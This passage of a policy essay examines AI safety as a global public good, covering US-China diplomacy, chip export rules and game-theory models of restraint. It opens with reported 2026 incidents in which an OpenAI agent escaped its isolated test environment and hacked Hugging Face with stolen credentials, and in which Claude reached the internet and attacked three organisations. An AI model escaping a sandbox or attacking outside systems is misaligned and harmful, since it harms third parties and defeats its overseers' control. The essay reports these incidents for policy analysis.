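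An incident in July 2026 tested this. An AI agent from OpenAI escaped a testing environment that was supposed to be isolated and, without being told to, hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It used stolen credentials and a previously unknown security flaw, according to Boone (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. Anthropic also disclosed that its Claude model had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

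Blomquist and colleagues had cited testing protocols as an example of a safety problem that appears locally first. This testing problem spread to another company when the agent reached its servers.

California, where OpenAI is based, already had a local rule, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53). It requires the largest developers to produce safety frameworks, report certain incidents and protect whistleblowers, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, according to *Trust but Verify* (2026) by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues. Singer also co-authored the 2025 report with Siegel. The spread of these rules is good evidence for "local first", especially since the US federal government has opposed state regulation of advanced AI, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes.

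But state officials said the break-in did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Governor Gavin Newsom had signed SB 53 after vetoing a broader bill. Months earlier, ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) had warned that the state also had no systematic way to check compliance and would have to depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. In August, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

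California sued OpenAI on 16 November, almost four months after the company disclosed the break-in. The state accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices and of being a public nuisance, both general legal claims that long predate AI. The state's main allegations, as described in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), are that OpenAI told officials it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, overlooked obvious signs of escape in the weeks before the attack, and then withheld information from investigators. The state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation and a court order to change the company's practices.

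OpenAI replied that it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and strengthened its safeguards. It also said that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. Anthropic's disclosure gives that claim some support. The claim is also the kind of defence that Blomquist and colleagues had feared, in which a shared problem becomes a reason to blame no one in particular. Other companies' accidents don't show that OpenAI took enough care with its own tests.

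The European Commission moved more slowly. On 2 August, after the break-in, it gained the power to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models, and in October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information. On 6 December Stanciuc reported that the Commission was still assessing their replies and that formal investigations could begin that month or in January. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. However, the Act exempts research, and Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether it covers models that escape from testing. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as failures to assess risk.

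These responses came too late to prevent the break-in, though they may make the next one less likely. Nuclear rules also improved only after the accident at Three Mile Island, but regulators then had years to refine them. AI is changing much faster, and Blomquist and colleagues themselves warn that the chance to correct mistakes may disappear once advanced systems are in use. "Local first" therefore works only if local rules apply before a dangerous test begins. An international treaty could have missed the break-in too if it had California's reporting threshold and Europe's exemption for research.

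## What does the idea mean for the United States and China, and what has followed?

Any treaty on AI safety would depend mostly on the United States and China, whose companies build the most advanced AI. Blomquist and Siegel both specialise in the relationship between the two countries, but they and their colleagues never analyse it in the paper. They write instead about "great powers" and "strategic competitors", and come closest to naming the two countries when they say that the states with the most advanced AI are also competing with one another.

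### What rivals withhold and what they could share

The authors argue that because safety and capability overlap, a state may keep a safety advance secret, especially when it fears its rival's AI more than it fears accidents. A great power may still supply some safety out of self-interest, as in a privileged group, but it decides what to release. To get rivals to share more, the authors suggest "trusted intermediaries" or "selective disclosure protocols", which would spread the main methods while protecting the sensitive details.

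Suppose American researchers find a better way to keep AI agents inside a test environment. If Chinese developers used it, a Chinese accident would be less likely to hurt Americans, a benefit worth 30 to the United States. But the full method would also help China build better agents, which Washington counts as a loss of 50, so it keeps the method secret. A partial version might provide 25 of the safety benefit with a loss of only 10, so publishing it would leave the United States 15 ahead.

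Whether such a version exists depends on the research, and the authors' lists show how hard it can be to separate safety from capability. A neutral institute could act as an intermediary by testing both countries' models and announcing only whether they passed, but it would need access to systems that both governments want to protect. The authors don't explain how it would get that access.

They also hope countries outside the rivalry could become "safety entrepreneurs", but concede that the countries with the most advanced AI are all part of it. Singapore, for example, can host scientists from both sides, as it did in May 2026, but it has no frontier developer whose methods it could share.

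Another option is to present AI safety as a national security issue. The authors expect this to bring attention and money, but also to narrow the range of risks governments consider and make cooperation harder. This part of the argument is closest to Siegel's own research on security narratives.

### The restrictions of January 2025

The authors' main example of recent American policy contains a mistake. They write that the Biden administration's "executive orders in January 2025" moved towards restricting the transfer of AI technology and could divide the world into AI "haves" and "have-nots". But the order they cite, from 14 January, is about building data centres and power supplies for AI on federal land.

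The restrictions were in a separate regulation, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which the Commerce Department released a day earlier. It let 18 allies buy advanced chips almost freely, limited how many most other countries could buy, and kept China barred. It also restricted exports of the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of the most powerful closed models. The paper's point was therefore sound, although its citation doesn't support it.

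The rule never took full effect. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of it, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. Older controls on selling chips to China stayed in place, and policy has since both loosened and tightened. Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell China its H200 chip, but CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists new American curbs on AI chips among the threats to better relations in November 2026.

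### What Chinese researchers have meant by the phrase

Chinese researchers used the idea before Siegel and Blomquist did. In July 2024 a group released a working report, *AI Safety as Global Public Goods*, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. According to Blomquist and colleagues, the report treats the capacity to govern AI as the public good and discusses safety together with reliability and fairness.

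The working report lists "Jia, K." and "Zhao, J." as authors. They are very probably Kai Jia and Jing Zhao, two of Siegel's co-authors, because the names match and the English version is on the website of Jia's school at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. If they are, the 2025 report partly continues a Chinese project, and Western researchers did not simply bring the idea to China.

The Venice statement of September 2024 focuses more on catastrophe. It came from the third International Dialogue on AI Safety, part of a series of meetings between scientists from China and the West. The participants included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell from the West and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin from China. They concluded that the global nature of AI risks makes it "necessary to recognize AI safety as a global public good".

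Tsinghua University's *Western and Chinese scientists* (2024) describes three proposals in the statement:

- agreements and institutions that would prepare countries for AI emergencies
- a framework under which developers would have to give stronger assurances that advanced AI is safe
- more funding for safety research and for ways to verify what developers and states claim about their systems

The scientists also wanted states to treat safety as an area for academic and technical cooperation, even while they compete elsewhere. On the second day, the scientists presented the statement to policymakers, including Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland.

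Nobody at the meeting could commit a government to any of this. In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels compares the meeting to the 1955 manifesto in which Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell called on scientists from East and West to warn of nuclear war. That manifesto led to the Pugwash conferences, where Soviet and Western scientists discussed arms control for decades. The conferences gave negotiators ideas and contacts, but treaties were still possible only once governments wanted them.

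### AI safety or AI itself?

Chinese leaders usually speak of AI itself, rather than AI safety, as a public good. At the World AI Conference in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang said that AI should be an international public good that benefits humanity. He warned that a few countries and companies could monopolise it, and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), probably with headquarters in Shanghai. Xi Jinping promoted the organisation at a summit in South Korea that autumn, where he also spoke of AI as a public good.

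If AI safety is a public good, Kenya benefits from a lower risk of disaster whether or not it uses AI. For AI itself to be a public good, someone must also make sure that Kenya can use it.

Some AI comes close to fitting the definition of a public good. When a developer publishes a model's weights, one more download leaves no less for anyone else, and the developer can't take the model back. By contrast, a company that runs a chatbot can refuse customers, and every answer uses computing power. Chinese companies have published many of the best models with open weights, so China's official position has some basis. Running these models still takes chips and electricity, which are private goods.

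Publishing weights can also make AI less safe. Users can train away a published model's safeguards, and its developer can't withdraw it if it turns out to help people make weapons. A policy that makes AI more of a public good can therefore reduce the supply of AI safety. This conflict remains in the Chinese government's 2025 action plan on AI governance, which covers both safety and access.

China presents WAICO as a way to cooperate on innovation, narrow the gap between rich and poor countries, and coordinate rules and standards. On a sympathetic reading, this meets a real need, because most countries have few advanced chips and little influence over AI. The American rule of January 2025 showed how easily others could limit their supply of chips. The proposal also addresses the 2025 report's recurring concern for poorer countries.

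Sceptics can point out how much China stands to gain. Its companies would find new customers, its officials would influence standards, and its diplomats would have a stronger case against American chip controls, because withholding a "public good" from poor countries sounds worse than refusing to sell them a product. Both readings could be right, since a great power that supplies a good out of self-interest still supplies it, though it may do so on terms that mainly suit itself, as Blomquist and colleagues warned. A fair test of WAICO would be whether its members could agree on rules that China's own developers found burdensome, such as a duty to report accidents.

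### What the two governments agreed in 2026

The Trump administration has rejected global governance of AI. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 describes AI as a race that America must win and calls for countering Chinese influence in international bodies. That September, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to take central control of AI. But this opposition did not rule out a bilateral deal with China.

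The two governments held official talks on AI risk in Geneva in May 2024, then stopped for about two years. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, reports that before the talks resumed, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China. American officials worry instead that sharing safety research will help China catch up. Thorbecke wanted each side to learn what the other fears about AI and how it manages the danger, and wanted the talks kept separate from trade negotiations.

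By mid-September, fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for Xi's visit to Washington, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). There, Trump and Xi agreed to hold a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical announcements from both governments, except that the American text has "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese one has "AI". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) notes that the White House claimed both leaders had agreed to use "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred term.

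On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in a speech that the United States expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in charge. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), which describes the speech, also reports that Trump had been reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

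This was a cautious place to begin, because Bucknall and colleagues had rated the risk of sharing protocols, such as one for reporting incidents, as minimal and the risk of sharing evaluations as only somewhat higher.

Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, points out that the agreement has no means of verification or enforcement and wouldn't restrain either country's AI development. Lonergan therefore compares it to Cold War confidence-building measures, which were voluntary steps to make rivals less secretive and reduce the chance that an accident or misunderstanding would lead to conflict. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements as late as 17 November did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

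In economic terms, the channel is a club good, because Washington and Beijing can keep its warnings from everybody else. But if a warning prevents a war or stops a runaway system, other countries benefit too. The two powers have good reasons to pay for the channel themselves, since it is cheap and each wants to hear about the other's accidents.

Each country has less reason to report its own AI incidents. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, an early warning from Washington could limit the damage and keep Beijing from mistaking the break-in for an attack. But the warning would also embarrass Washington and expose a weakness. Without agreed thresholds, officials could easily decide that an incident wasn't serious enough to report.

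Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). It was their third meeting of the year. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Ng (2026) expected a fourth at the G20 summit in Miami in December and described renewed friction over chips. Thorbecke hopes safety can be separated from trade, but that will be hard while the same two leaders negotiate over both.

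### Is restraint rational?

An alert channel leaves both countries free to build AI as fast as they like. Agreeing to slow down is much harder, and the prisoner's dilemma suggests that neither country will. Martin and Kelly (2026) disagree, arguing in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state.

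The disagreement depends partly on what winning would be worth. Suppose the outcomes for one state are as follows:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **State holds back** | 3 | 0 |
| **State races** | 4 | 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. The state gains 1 by racing whatever its rival does, so it would race even if it were certain that its rival was holding back.

Racing alone might instead be worth only 2, because the winner could lose control of the AI it rushed to build. The state then does best by doing the same as its rival. If *p* is the probability that the rival holds back, the state can expect 3*p* from holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) from racing, so holding back is better when *p* is above one half. If racing alone were worth 2.8, the state would need to be about 83% sure that its rival would hold back.

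Wagman (2026) states the same condition in words in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*: restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. Each side can have that confidence without trust if it can check what the other is doing. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly argue that states can constrain the development and release of frontier AI in ways that others can verify and audit.

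Verification alone wouldn't solve the original prisoner's dilemma, because a state that knew its rival was holding back would still gain by racing. To hold back, the state would also need to expect a penalty for cheating. If sanctions or the rival's return to racing lowered its payoff by 2, racing alone would again be worth only 2.

Leaders may not see the outcomes this way. Lonergan quotes Trump's view that "whoever wins AI wins", and *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) notes that Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity. Someone who holds both views is in the first game. Xi's statements about human control fit the second game better, but China's latest five-year plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology.

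The two countries also start from different positions. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China won't accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. Mutual restraint might then be worth 3 to the United States but less than 1 to China, which would rather keep racing. Salib wants Washington to threaten throttling to press for a mutual deal. That could change Beijing's calculation, but it would also confirm the suspicion that safety talks are a form of containment.

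The United States and China can cooperate to some extent without restraining their AI development. The University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) argues that the United States has a security interest in making AI safer even if it doesn't trust China, share its best models or slow down. The September 2026 agreement is based on much the same reasoning.

### The research questions and later work

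Blomquist and colleagues end with seven groups of questions:

- core needs, such as which risks require collective action and which minimum safety requirements should apply everywhere
- which elements of AI safety are public goods, and whether a benefit can be excludable while the harm from its failure is not
- how to include countries that mainly use AI built elsewhere
- how to share safety advances while protecting legitimate security interests
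- how governments, companies and others respond when someone calls AI safety a global public good
- how to measure safety and tell real improvements from "safety-washing"
- which technical tools, funding and economic incentives would increase supply

Later work most directly addresses the fourth group. Bucknall and colleagues assessed which kinds of research rivals could share, participants in the Singapore meeting proposed specific things to share, and Martin and Kelly addressed verification. Siegel's co-authors did some of this work. On the second group, Stinckwich and colleagues examined how far AI systems can be public goods, though not AI safety in particular. Ren and colleagues' study of safety tests addresses the sixth group, but it came out before the 2025 report.

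The fifth group includes the question that matters most for the report's practical value, which is how far talk of global public goods has led to collective action. The diplomacy of 2026 offers a little evidence. When Washington and Beijing announced their September agreement, their first joint step on AI incidents, they wrote about risks, benefits and incidents, and the Chinese side added human control. Neither government justified the step by calling safety a public good.
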